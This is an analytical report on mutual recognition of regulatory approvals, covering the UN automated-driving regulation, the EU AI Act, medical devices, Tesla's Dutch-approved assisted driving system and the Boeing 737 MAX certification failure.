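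If most parties apply the UN regulation on fully autonomous vehicles, a single authority's decision could open dozens of markets. *UN adopts the first global regulation allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Beedham and Bansal, 2026) reports that François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, expects less duplication of approvals. Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals, as its delegate reminded the working party in a session reported by GlobalAutoRegs. It can therefore accept other countries' approvals but has none of its own for them to recognise.

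GlobalAutoRegs lists the version under the 1998 Agreement as "GTR No. 26". A GTR, or global technical regulation, is a model for national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists 12 votes in favour, including those of China, the European Union and the United States, and three abstentions, by Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia. The regulation entered the agreement's register on the day of the vote. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and to tell the forum in writing if it concludes that it can't.

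China has already written its own national standard, which its delegate described as based on the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published the standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July, and it will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. A maker could probably reuse much of its European safety case in China, but a European certificate would have no legal force there.

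Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the UN text on automated driving into its regulations. Federal law requires American vehicle standards to be specific and objective, whereas the UN text includes requirements such as one that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The global version of the text still had to be usable in countries that have no approval authority. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this version allows a designated assessor to review the safety case in place of an authority.

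The forum also amended about 90 older vehicle regulations. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the amendments allow for vehicles without driver controls, which could otherwise have failed rules written for vehicles with someone at the wheel.

### What the maker has to show

Both versions require the company to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design until the last car is taken out of service. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. Because these audits examine the organisation, they can reveal, for example, that nobody is responsible for investigating near misses, but they can't show that the car stops for cyclists.

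The safety case contains evidence about the car itself, along with a description of the operational design domain (ODD) and its geographical limits. If the maker claims that the car gives way at pedestrian crossings after dark, the evidence might be simulated encounters, track tests with dummies and a record of night driving. The maker would also explain why this evidence is enough and why the simulated pedestrians behave sufficiently like real ones.

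The maker must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that its simulation tools are credible. An annex describes animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists, which should help a host country with reindeer on its roads. During the drafting, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the working party put off the question.

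The authority or assessor can run confirmatory tests of its own. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it can choose scenarios inside the system's operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it, and run some of them in simulation. It can judge whether the maker's tests cover enough by looking at the surroundings, the car's behaviours, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road, though under the draft none of these is enough alone. If the car crashes during testing, the maker has to find the cause and, if the system contributed, show before approval what it has changed.

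After approval, the maker must monitor its cars, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Every vehicle must also carry a device that records safety-related data. In a proposal for the guidance, the European Commission says the maker should analyse every occurrence but need not correct everything it finds.

These reports are the host's best chance of discovering that the original tests did not cover its conditions, but the host needs them broken down by country. Suppose 1,000 of a maker's 100,000 cars are in Finland and fail twice as often as the rest. The failure rate for the whole fleet would be only 1% higher than if the Finnish cars failed at the same rate as the others, which would be easy to miss.

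### Traffic law and the limits of recognition

UN vehicle rules harmonise how makers build and test cars, but each country writes its own traffic laws. The new text requires the system to obey those laws, so an authority in one country may have to judge whether a car follows the traffic laws of thirty others, written in languages its staff don't read.

Germany has tried to deal with this problem in an earlier UN regulation, No. 157, on automated lane keeping. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* says Germany proposed restoring a duty that the regulation once contained. Before granting an approval, an authority would have to inform its counterparts in the countries where the car is meant to drive, and include evidence that the system can comply with their traffic rules. In January 2026 Germany said it wanted to see the final wording of the new regulation before pursuing the proposal.

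China has set out in more detail how to test compliance with traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a method with 12 core driving tasks and 398 criteria, which testers apply in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. A host country could write a similar list for its own traffic code and ask for test results against it, even if it accepted everything else in a foreign safety case.

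The standard of the competent and careful driver also allows for national differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a draft under which the maker explains how it has applied the concept, "accounting for national specificities", and no approach counts as better than another. One maker might model a reference driver's reaction time, while another lists the behaviours expected of such a driver. The authority that grants the approval decides whether the explanation is good enough, and the other countries must accept its decision.

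Under older vehicle rules, mutual recognition works well for indicator lamps because any competent laboratory that measures the same lamp should get the same result. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission expert told the working party on automated vehicles during a 2019 discussion of cyber security that mutual recognition needed clear criteria for passing and failing, even for audits. The new rules rely on safety cases more than on such criteria, so two competent authorities could read the same file and reach different conclusions. A manufacturer could then apply to the more lenient authority, whose decision would bind all the others.

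Regulators have good reason to accept that risk, because a fixed test only measures how well a driving system handles the scenarios in it, and a maker can tune the software to those scenarios. Nobody has found a list of scenarios short enough to run and broad enough to represent a city. These limits are a reason to assess cars by safety case, but they don't mean that every country should be bound by the first authority's reading of one.

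The guidance document should make those readings more consistent. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the working party sent it to the forum's November 2026 session as an informal paper, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027. Regulation 185 should be in force by then, so the first authorities to apply the regulation may have only a draft of the guidance.

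Peer review between authorities would help too. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN Regulation No. 155 on cyber security requires an authority to upload information about its assessment at least 14 days before it grants an approval for the first time. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. That is enough time to notice that another authority's method is unusual, but hardly enough to examine a robotaxi's safety case. Britain circulated a paper on information sharing and peer review for automated driving in October 2024.

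The receiving countries don't need the expertise to repeat the assessment. Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities would apply to those that merely receive an approval, and Britain answered that they would apply only to those that grant one. This helps small countries, which could not easily hire such experts, but it also means that many of the countries bound by an approval may be unable to tell whether it was a good one.

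A country that accepts a foreign approval keeps two powers. Under the 1958 Agreement, if it finds that cars carrying an approval mark don't match the approved type, it can notify the authority that issued the approval and ban their sale until the maker fixes them. It also decides who may run driverless vehicles on its roads. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects Britain to use the UN requirements at the approval stage but keep its own authorisation and operator licensing under the Automated Vehicles Act. A robotaxi with a UN approval could therefore be legal to sell in London but not allowed to carry passengers there.

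The UN experts have listed the recognition provisions and the treatment of software updates for review. They also list remote assistance as a subject the first version does not address. Waymo's school-bus violation in January 2026 came after a remote agent gave a wrong answer, so an approval under the first version may provide little assurance against this kind of failure.

### Foreign testing bodies under the EU's AI Act

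Article 39 of the AI Act allows the narrower kind of recognition. A testing or certification body outside the EU may do the work of a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. To qualify, the outside body must be based in a country that has an agreement with the EU, and it must meet the Act's requirements for independence and competence or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

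Article 39 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025, but no agreement appears to cover the Act. The EU's older agreements with the United States, Canada, Japan and others cover goods such as radio equipment. An American laboratory allowed to certify radios under one of these agreements cannot use it to certify facial recognition software.

Even with an agreement, the foreign body would assess the system against the EU's requirements. An approval under American law would not count by itself, so the EU and the US would not need to share a standard. The EU would have to trust the body, which would have to check that the data suited the European setting, as the Act requires.

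The lack of an agreement leaves many products unaffected, because the Act lets most makers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. An American company that sells software for ranking job applicants would normally do its own assessment. A maker of AI for medical devices more often needs an outside body, which for now must be in the EU. That body can read American test results, but it must reach its own conclusion and issue the certificate.

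### Reliance on foreign approvals of medical devices

Regulators of medical devices use reliance far more than regulators of cars do, partly because few countries have the resources to assess every device in full. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share a programme in which one audit of a manufacturer's quality system serves all five, though each country still decides which devices to admit.

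Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), accepts evidence from European notified bodies and from the American, Canadian, Japanese and Singaporean authorities, among others. A local company must apply to add the device to the Australian register, and the TGA can audit the application. The TGA classifies diagnostic software by the harm a wrong answer could do, so a program may fall into a higher class in Australia than in its home country and need stronger foreign evidence. In its guidance on AI, the TGA also asks makers to show that their data suit the patients on whom doctors will use the program.

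Singapore's Health Sciences Authority is quicker. It has a shortened review for devices approved by at least one of its reference agencies, which include the FDA and the EU's notified bodies. Standalone medical apps in the two middle risk classes can qualify for immediate registration if they have one such approval and no known safety problems anywhere. The authority's guidelines for AI devices cover training data, validation and how clinicians will use the output, which are the right topics for a program such as Transpara. But with immediate registration, the authority has no time to examine this information before the app goes on sale. In effect, it checks that the app is the approved product and relies on the maker and on monitoring to deal with local conditions.

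Britain's regulator, the MHRA, has been more cautious about AI. In May 2024 it published plans for a route to market based on approvals from Australia, Canada, the EU and the United States. It proposed to exclude software, including AI, that was approved abroad on the basis of its similarity to an earlier device. The FDA clears most AI devices this way.

That exclusion is consistent with the transfer argument. Clearance by comparison shows that a new program is about as safe and effective as an older one, which may have been cleared by comparison with an even older one. Britain would have to trace these comparisons back to find out what anyone had tested, and on which patients. But a program cleared this way may have excellent trials behind it, and the rule would exclude it because of the procedure its maker used. A better rule would let the maker submit those trials.

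### American cars and the trade deals of 2025

In 2025 the American government asked its trading partners to accept cars built to American standards, as part of wider deals on tariffs. In a joint statement on 21 August 2025, the United States and the EU said they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. No EU law admitting American-certified cars in general appears to have followed. The United States cut its tariff on European cars in September 2025.

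Safety campaigners objected that EU rules protect pedestrians better. Crash records can help show whether the two sets of rules are equivalent. In 2015, during an earlier round of trade talks, researchers from the University of Michigan and Chalmers University in Sweden compared these records and found that people in European cars were less likely to suffer serious injuries in frontal and side crashes, while American cars did better in rollovers. Regulators deciding on equivalence would have had to weigh these differences, and the answer could depend on which kind of crash is more common in the host country.

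Japan has done more. Under its deal, it agreed to accept American-built cars with American safety certification "without additional testing". Its transport ministry created a procedure for this in February 2026, and Toyota, an early user, began selling American-built models in Japan that spring.

South Korea already had such a rule. Its free-trade agreement with the United States lets each American maker sell up to 50,000 cars a year that meet American standards instead of Korean ones. In November 2025 Korea promised to remove the limit, but this makes little immediate difference because all American makers together sent it only about 47,000 cars in 2024.

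A country that accepts American car standards is accepting a different test for ordinary parts, but it may be accepting driver assistance systems like Tesla's with no test at all. American federal standards don't specify how such a system must handle a junction or a lane change.

In November 2025 Tesla introduced its supervised driving system in Korea on American-built cars imported under the trade agreement. Most Teslas in Korea are built in Shanghai and have to meet Korean rules, which are closer to the UN's. Their owners did not get the system, although they drive on the same roads.

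## Tesla's driver assistance in Europe

Tesla needed approval before it could offer its supervised driving system in the European Union, whereas in Korea it could offer the system on American-built cars without a local test. Tesla has published much of its evidence, so outsiders can check each premise of its argument that validation elsewhere also applies in Europe.

Tesla's system steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions, using eight cameras and a neural network trained on examples of human driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over. This makes it level 2 on SAE's scale, and any record of its safety reflects both the software and the driver supervising it. Tesla called it Full Self-Driving (Supervised) until autumn 2026, when it changed the name to Tesla Assisted Driving. Critics had said the old name could mislead drivers.

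### An exemption for new technology

UN Regulation No. 171 governs assistance systems of this kind in Europe. It restricts the manoeuvres that a system may start by itself and, on most roads, expects drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla's system does not comply. Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's main law on vehicle approval, lets authorities admit new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The procedure has five stages:

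1. The maker explains why its technology cannot meet a rule, and presents tests to prove that it is at least as safe as the rule requires.
2. A national authority may then grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country.
3. Other member states may recognise that approval for their own territory without waiting for the rest.
4. The member states vote on an EU-wide authorisation in a committee called the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. It needs the support of 55% of the states, which means 15 of the 27, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population.
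5. If the vote succeeds, the approval becomes valid throughout the EU. If the EU refuses the authorisation, the provisional approvals lapse six months later.

According to Traficom, the Finnish agency, if the vote succeeds, the Commission must adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology, which will take about two years. After that, every manufacturer can use it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that a single national approval ends up setting the rules for everyone. Tesla's system also appears to go beyond the amendments to Regulation 171 that governments were already preparing, according to ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). RDW notes that Ford had already used the same procedure, Article 39, to get approval for a system that lets drivers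 take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

### From the Dutch approval to the December meeting

RDW granted the provisional approval on 10 April 2026. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium were among the first to recognise it. According to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, twelve EU states had done so by early December, most recently Italy, but Germany had not.

Traficom had expected the EU vote in October. In late November the Commission postponed the meeting to 15 December, as reported in The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Even then a vote was not certain, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Jakobi also reports that the Commission said in a letter that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary before an EU-wide release.

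France at first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, and in September it announced its own tests. On 4 December its transport minister said France would vote in favour, according to *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

Recognising the Dutch approval does not commit a country to vote for it, and Estonia was undecided in June. If the Netherlands, France and every country that had recognised the approval voted yes, Tesla would have about 14 states and need one more. The population condition is harder to meet because most of the early supporters are small. Germany has about 19% of the EU's people and France about 15%. Four or more states can block a decision if they have more than 35% of the population between them, so Germany and France would have needed only two small allies.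 Without France, Germany would need allies with more than 16%, such as Spain, Poland and one other state.

### The five exemptions

In Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's published dossier, it asks for five exemptions from Regulation 171:

1. On motorways, the system may start manoeuvres itself and need not ask drivers to hold the wheel, provided that a camera can monitor them.
2. The same applies on other roads.
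3. The system may start a manoeuvre even if it has just detected that the driver is distracted.
4. It may corner harder than the regulation allows.
5. In certain cases it may exceed the speed limit it has detected, to suit the surrounding traffic.

For the third exemption, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million North American lane changes came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver, though that is still 13 million in two months. It adds that its trained drivers in Europe nearly always checked their surroundings before the car changed lanes, but it counts a glance at the car's screen as a check. For the fourth exemption, it argues that the system rarely exceeds a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. On European roads other than motorways, its test cars exceeded that level about once every three miles, although owners driving by hand did so more than three times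 as often.

The natural comparison under Article 39 is with a car whose assistance system complies with Regulation 171, but Tesla compares its system with people driving Teslas manually. A hands-off system could be safer than manual driving and still be less safe than a hands-on version of the same software. RDW's conclusion at least makes the right comparison, with other driver assistance systems.

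### 793,000 European miles without a collision

Tesla's engineering drivers covered 793,000 miles with the system in eight European countries, and the company attributes no collisions during those miles to the system. The zero-failure bound puts the rate of such collisions at no more than 3.8 per million miles, at 95% confidence (3 ÷ 0.793). The dossier also gives a larger total of 993,940 miles, which would lower the bound to 3.0.

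In North America, manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had between 0.2 and 1.0 major collisions per million miles, depending on the type of road. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or similar device. The European test miles therefore cannot rule out that the system's crash rate is nearly four times American drivers' rate on local roads, or about 18 times their rate on highways.

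Nothing suggests that the system is that bad, but almost any driver would probably have a clean record over this distance. On the test fleet's mix of roads, European owners who drive their Teslas by hand have about 0.24 major collisions per million miles. That is about 0.2 of a collision over 793,000 miles, so an ordinary owner would have roughly a four in five chance of having none. To show with 95% confidence that the system is at least as safe as that owner, Tesla would need more than 12 million miles without a major collision.

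Tesla's trained drivers also had no collisions in the 1.95 million miles they drove by hand in Europe to collect examples for training the software. On this evidence, the clean record could be due to the drivers as easily as to the system.

### From American crashes to European roads

Because the system has so few miles of use in Europe, the claim that it prevents crashes depends on data from North America. Owners there drove 1.9 billion miles with it in the first ten months of 2025 and had 382 major collisions. The table gives major collisions per million miles for that period. All the cars in it have active safety features.

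| Type of road | North America, by hand | North America, with the system | Europe, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Main roads | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Busier urban roads | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Local access roads | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In North America, the system's rates are 40% to 69% lower than those for manual driving. The difference is much smaller when the system is compared with manual driving in Europe. There is no difference on highways, and the difference on local roads is well within the margin of error. Tesla nevertheless states in its summary that the American system outperforms European manual driving on every type of road.

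If we reweight the rates to the mix of roads that European owners use, the system has about 50% fewer major collisions than North Americans driving by hand, but only 14% fewer than Europeans driving by hand. The better forecast for Europe depends on why European driving is safer. If European roads are safer, the system should benefit from them too, and might halve the European rate as well. If European drivers are more careful, handing the steering to software loses part of that advantage, and 14% is closer. The actual reduction is probably between the two, since the driver still supervises. Even 14% would be a small improvement on manual driving, but only if the American figures measure the system's effect and apply to the European version.

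Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results are not causal estimates. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, so they may use it less in hard conditions. Suppose the collision rate on some type of road is 0.5 per million miles in easy conditions and 2 in hard ones, with or without the system. If 20% of manual miles but only 5% of the system's miles are in hard conditions, the overall rates will be 0.8 for manual driving and 0.575 for the system. The system will appear to prevent 28% of collisions when it prevents none. A bias of this size couldn't explain the whole American difference, but it is twice the 14% advantage over European drivers.

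The comparison has some good points. Tesla attributes a collision to the system if the system was active at any time in the preceding five seconds, so a crash still counts as the system's when the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. Tesla also says it spent several months validating the collision data with RDW.

Tesla's data would leave out most collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, which is a serious omission in evidence for a system that will drive through Amsterdam. Tesla records a collision if an airbag or similar restraint deploys or if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. When a two-tonne car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car slows by only about 2 km/h.

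Premise 2, that the evidence is about the product on offer, is harder to defend. The 1.9 billion miles were driven with the American version, which RDW says is not comparable to the European one. The driver monitoring also differs, and Tesla notes that the study of driver distraction during lane changes used the North American version. Tesla describes monitoring as one of the pillars of the system's safety, so changing it could change the collision rate. The European monitoring is now stricter, which probably helps, but nobody can use American crashes to calculate how much. The evidence about the hardware applies better to Europe, because the American data come only from cars with the generation of computer and cameras that Tesla wanted to use there.

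RDW's own comparison of Teslas with and without the system avoids the problem of different versions, because the test vehicles had driven in Europe. The European driving came to 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles), a little more than Tesla's dossier reports but still too little to compare crash rates. The American evidence is large enough for that, but it concerns a different version of the system.

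### Indirect signs of safety and the city routes

Tesla tried to fill this gap with surrogates, events that should correlate with crashes but happen more often. It counted emergency braking, hard acceleration, hard cornering, and use of the horn and indicators. On European motorways, automatic emergency braking intervened 7.6 times per million miles with the system on and 113 times when owners drove manually. There was no improvement on local roads, where it intervened 683 times per million miles with the system on and 654 times when owners drove manually, though the 683 figure is based on only 37 events.

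Reuters asked seven traffic-safety researchers to examine the method, as reported in Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). They said that honking and indicator use are poor signs of danger. Hard braking is better, but its relation to crash rates is not well established. They also objected that Tesla had compared its own trained drivers with ordinary owners. Tesla answers in the dossier that it trains these drivers to interfere as little as possible, so that the figures reflect the software. That is a fair point about cornering, which the software controls, but not about honking, because only the driver can sound the horn. All seven concluded that the study provides no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes, which is Tesla's main claim in its European campaign.

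The tests on fixed routes are more informative about how the software behaves. Tesla chose one difficult route in each of Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen, and says it had not trained the system on any of them. Each test was an encounter with something such as a roundabout or a crossing, and counted as failed if the safety driver had to step in to keep the car safe or within the law. Tesla reports an overall pass rate of 99% across more than 230,000 tests, with no safety-critical events.

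The 230,000 tests come from about 610 drives along the same six routes, so they are far from independent. The system failed about 2,270 of them, which is nearly four per drive, or roughly one every ten kilometres. The number of interventions would be somewhat lower if Tesla counted some of them twice, for example against both a junction and its traffic light. The system failed 7% of its tests at stop signs, 7% of those on keeping out of bus lanes and 2.5% of those at traffic lights.

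These results are consistent with a useful assistant, and Tesla picked the routes to be hard. They also show how much the system's safety depends on an attentive driver. A trained tester expects mistakes, but an owner may stop expecting them after a month of faultless commuting. ETSC argues that the better such a system appears, the worse people become at supervising it, and that driver monitoring reduces this effect without removing it. Six months of data on how ordinary European owners behave would be better evidence on this point than any number of test drives by engineers.

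### The speed offset

Two functions let the car exceed the speed limit it has detected. Contextual Max Speed, the subject of the fifth exemption, lets the system raise its own maximum when the detected limit seems uncertain or wrong. Speed Offset lets the driver choose a margin in advance. Traficom explains that the car keeps adapting to the situation and may exceed the limit as it does so, rather than driving constantly at the higher speed as it would with cruise control.

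Until November, drivers could let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, it could therefore reach 75 km/h, where its braking distance is 2.25 times as long as at the limit. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that on 3 November RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a maximum margin of 10%. The car can now reach 55 km/h on the same street, which makes its braking distance 21% longer than at the limit. Jakobi adds that above 130 km/h drivers must hold the wheel, and that the car warns inattentive drivers earlier.

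Tesla gave the regulators two reasons for having an offset. A car that misreads the limit may drive too slowly, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit may disrupt traffic that doesn't. The first problem is real but minor. If the car reads 50 on a road where the limit is 80, a 50% offset lets it reach 75, but a 10% offset lets it reach only 55, so the driver has to press the accelerator. That inconvenience is worth accepting to prevent a setting that drivers can also use to speed on purpose.

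However, the 10% margin can still be dangerous when the car misreads the speed limit. If it reads 50 in a 30 km/h zone, the margin lets it drive at 55, which is 83% over the limit. Such errors may be common, since a Belgian safety group reported in September that the system often got speed limits wrong. The cut therefore does more to prevent deliberate speeding by drivers than accidental speeding by the car.

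The second reason raises the conflict between law and custom discussed earlier, which Tesla's evidence cannot settle. For the fifth exemption, the company examined 680 moments when a test car in Europe was exceeding the detected limit near other traffic. In 98% of them, the car was going no faster than the median vehicle around it. This shows that the system follows the traffic, but not that the traffic was within the limit. It also doesn't show how the system behaves on empty roads, which the sample excluded.

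Sweden's Transport Administration, which runs the state roads, objected to the offset in principle. In June it asked for the offset to be removed entirely and recommended a vote against the system if the offset stayed, according to Claims Journal (2026). The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body that represents the country in the committee, was still considering its position. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) took the same position as the Transport Administration in September and asked governments to reject both functions. Reducing the margin to 10% narrows the disagreement but does not resolve it, because a driver could still set the car to exceed the legal limit, for example to 55 in a 50 zone.

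### RDW's work and its independence

Besides reading Tesla's file, RDW spent more than 3,000 hours testing the system on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather, as part of an assessment that took over 18 months. The tests are good evidence that the system does what Tesla says in the situations RDW tried. They cannot reveal a rare kind of crash, for the same reason that Tesla's own test miles can't.

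In April, RDW announced that the system was safer than other driver assistance systems because it strictly monitors the driver. In June, after questions in the Dutch parliament, RDW wrote that the system was "at least as safe". The later wording matches the test in Article 39 and is easier to defend. But a country that recognised the approval in May based on the earlier wording relied on a stronger claim than RDW now makes.

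Reuters obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. The emails show that Tesla repeatedly asked RDW for a less intensive examination and tried, with some success, to influence the test methods and terms. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla also objected to a bill for €365,000. RDW's staff often replied in a conciliatory tone and wrote of shared objectives. Five specialists in automated-vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters and raised concerns about RDW's impartiality.

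RDW answered that it assesses every manufacturer's systems objectively and independently, and that contact with manufacturers is routine. Such contact is normal in type approval. An authority has to agree on test methods with a manufacturer whose technology fits no existing test, and a polite email does not prove that anyone lowered a standard. But premise 5 requires other countries to have a reason to trust RDW, and RDW cannot publish all its findings. Reuters reported that other regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch research, so a mistake in it could spread to all of them.

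In an earlier Reuters report in June, independent researchers called figures that Tesla had supplied to RDW misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, then refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*).

### What other countries asked

Finland published the most detailed questions of any authority. Traficom viewed the system positively overall and accepted that it often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but questioned whether a Finnish driver could correct it in time. A driver with both hands off the wheel first has to find it, perhaps while it is turning, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. That extra step could matter more on ice at 80 km/h than on a dry Dutch motorway.

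Traficom also asked about overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills, where cameras cannot see far ahead and Tesla warns in its manual that the system performs less well. It asked how the approval allowed for wear, since Tesla's maintenance programme has no regular inspections. It was still considering cars whose owners had fitted unusual tyres or lowered the suspension.

These questions are a gap analysis in practice. Tesla's dossier contains little evidence for answering them, because its six city routes went no further north than Copenhagen and its Finnish total was 40,064 miles. Even if there were no collisions over that distance, the true rate could still be as high as about 75 per million miles. Tesla had held Finnish test permits for several years, so Traficom could at least draw on trial use by the company's own drivers. Finland recognised the approval in November, after the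 changes to the speed offset.

Germany delayed recognising the approval, although Tesla had driven about 194,000 test miles there, more than in any other European country. Germany, France and others pressed for the changes that Tesla made in the autumn. The rule on holding the wheel above 130 km/h matters most in Germany, where parts of the motorway network have no speed limit. German owners lost some months of use because of the delay, but their government had more influence than if it had recognised the approval in the spring.

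ETSC asked ministers not to recognise the approval until somebody other than Tesla had answered its questions in public. Its June letter, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), pointed out that American federal authorities were investigating the American version for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras were impaired. A fault in one version is a good reason to look for it in the other, even if American successes don't count in Europe. Tesla's supporters could call this a double standard, but a few hundred local tests could find a common fault, whereas no small test could confirm a low crash rate.

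### Evidence since the approval

RDW made Tesla report on the system's operation and safety every month instead of every year. In June it said that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres since April "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 kilometres per car in ten weeks, much less than cars usually cover, so the figure presumably includes only distance driven with the system on.

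If so, this could be the best evidence in the case, because it covers the European version, driven by ordinary owners on the roads of a country that approved it. At the average European rate for manual driving, owners would have had about four major collisions over that distance. If they had none, the zero-failure bound would be 0.2 per million miles, below the European average of 0.29. But RDW did not say what counts as a relevant incident. If it left out crashes that it blamed on another driver or on the Tesla's own driver, the comparison is invalid. The monthly reports could settle the matter if RDW published the number of collisions of every kind, including those with cyclists, by type of road.

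The same figures would still not cover Finnish winters or French roundabouts, and it is unclear who will collect the evidence there. At a meeting on 1 July, Switzerland asked whether RDW would analyse the monitoring data for countries that adopt its approval. According to ETSC, RDW replied that if something happened in one of those countries, it would discuss it with the authorities there. This leaves a gap in monitoring if each country's authorities assume that the Dutch are doing it. ETSC wants independent investigators to treat crashes involving the system as they treat aviation accidents, because one software fault can affect every car that runs the same version. France made a more modest request alongside its support, asking Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and a prompt response to French drivers' reports.

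## When a regulator should rely on another

Few of the countries that recognised the Dutch approval of Tesla's system could easily have repeated RDW's tests. Whether they were right to rely on RDW depends on premise 5, that the host has reason to trust those who vouch for the evidence. The best evidence about such trust comes from aviation, where regulators have relied on one another for decades and the practice failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

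### What reliance saves

When a company designs an airliner in America, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates that decision for Europe. For European aircraft, the two agencies swap roles. In GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors, officials say this arrangement shortens the process and lets their specialists focus on what affects safety most. Certifying a new airliner takes several years, so a country that repeated all the work afterwards would keep its passengers in older aircraft for years longer.

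The argument is stronger for small countries. If a country has nobody who can assess a neural network that drives a car, its own review won't make the car safer. Such countries can also pool their experts. EASA certifies aircraft for 31 countries, four of them outside the EU, but by sharing one agency they give up the 30 additional opinions that separate agencies could provide.

Flying was very safe under this system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from ten aviation authorities and NASA, reports a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. That doesn't show that reliance made flying safe, but it is hard to argue that reliance rules out a good safety record.

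### How Europe approved the 737 MAX

The agreement behind this arrangement dates from 2008 and took effect in May 2011. Patrick Ky, then head of EASA, told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced European involvement in American projects, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that the agency's team concentrated on the main novelties pointed out to it, new compliance problems, and differences between European and American rules. The team looked closely at the engines, the new spoiler controls and the cockpit displays. Both agencies approved the aircraft in March 2017.

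The aircraft also had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions to improve handling. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to EASA as new or critical.

The FAA did not understand it well either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the agency had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing's staff and had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. Boeing designed the software for high-speed turns, then adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive without consistently updating the safety analyses. MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that assesses training did not fully know about it.

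EASA had therefore trusted the FAA, which had trusted Boeing. A gap analysis would not have helped, because the sensor could fail in the same way over Europe as over America. Premise 1, that the evidence is sound in the home country, was false, and EASA had no independent way to find out.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. On 7 November the FAA told airlines which procedure pilots should follow if the same fault occurred, and EASA endorsed the instruction that day. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. This time China and EASA acted before the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

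### What EASA then checked for itself

EASA spent more than 20 months on its own review, which covered the whole flight control system. Its pilots flew the aircraft and confirmed that it stayed stable without MCAS. EASA also found that damage to one bundle of wires could move the tail surface without a command, a danger unrelated to MCAS. It required airlines to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service.

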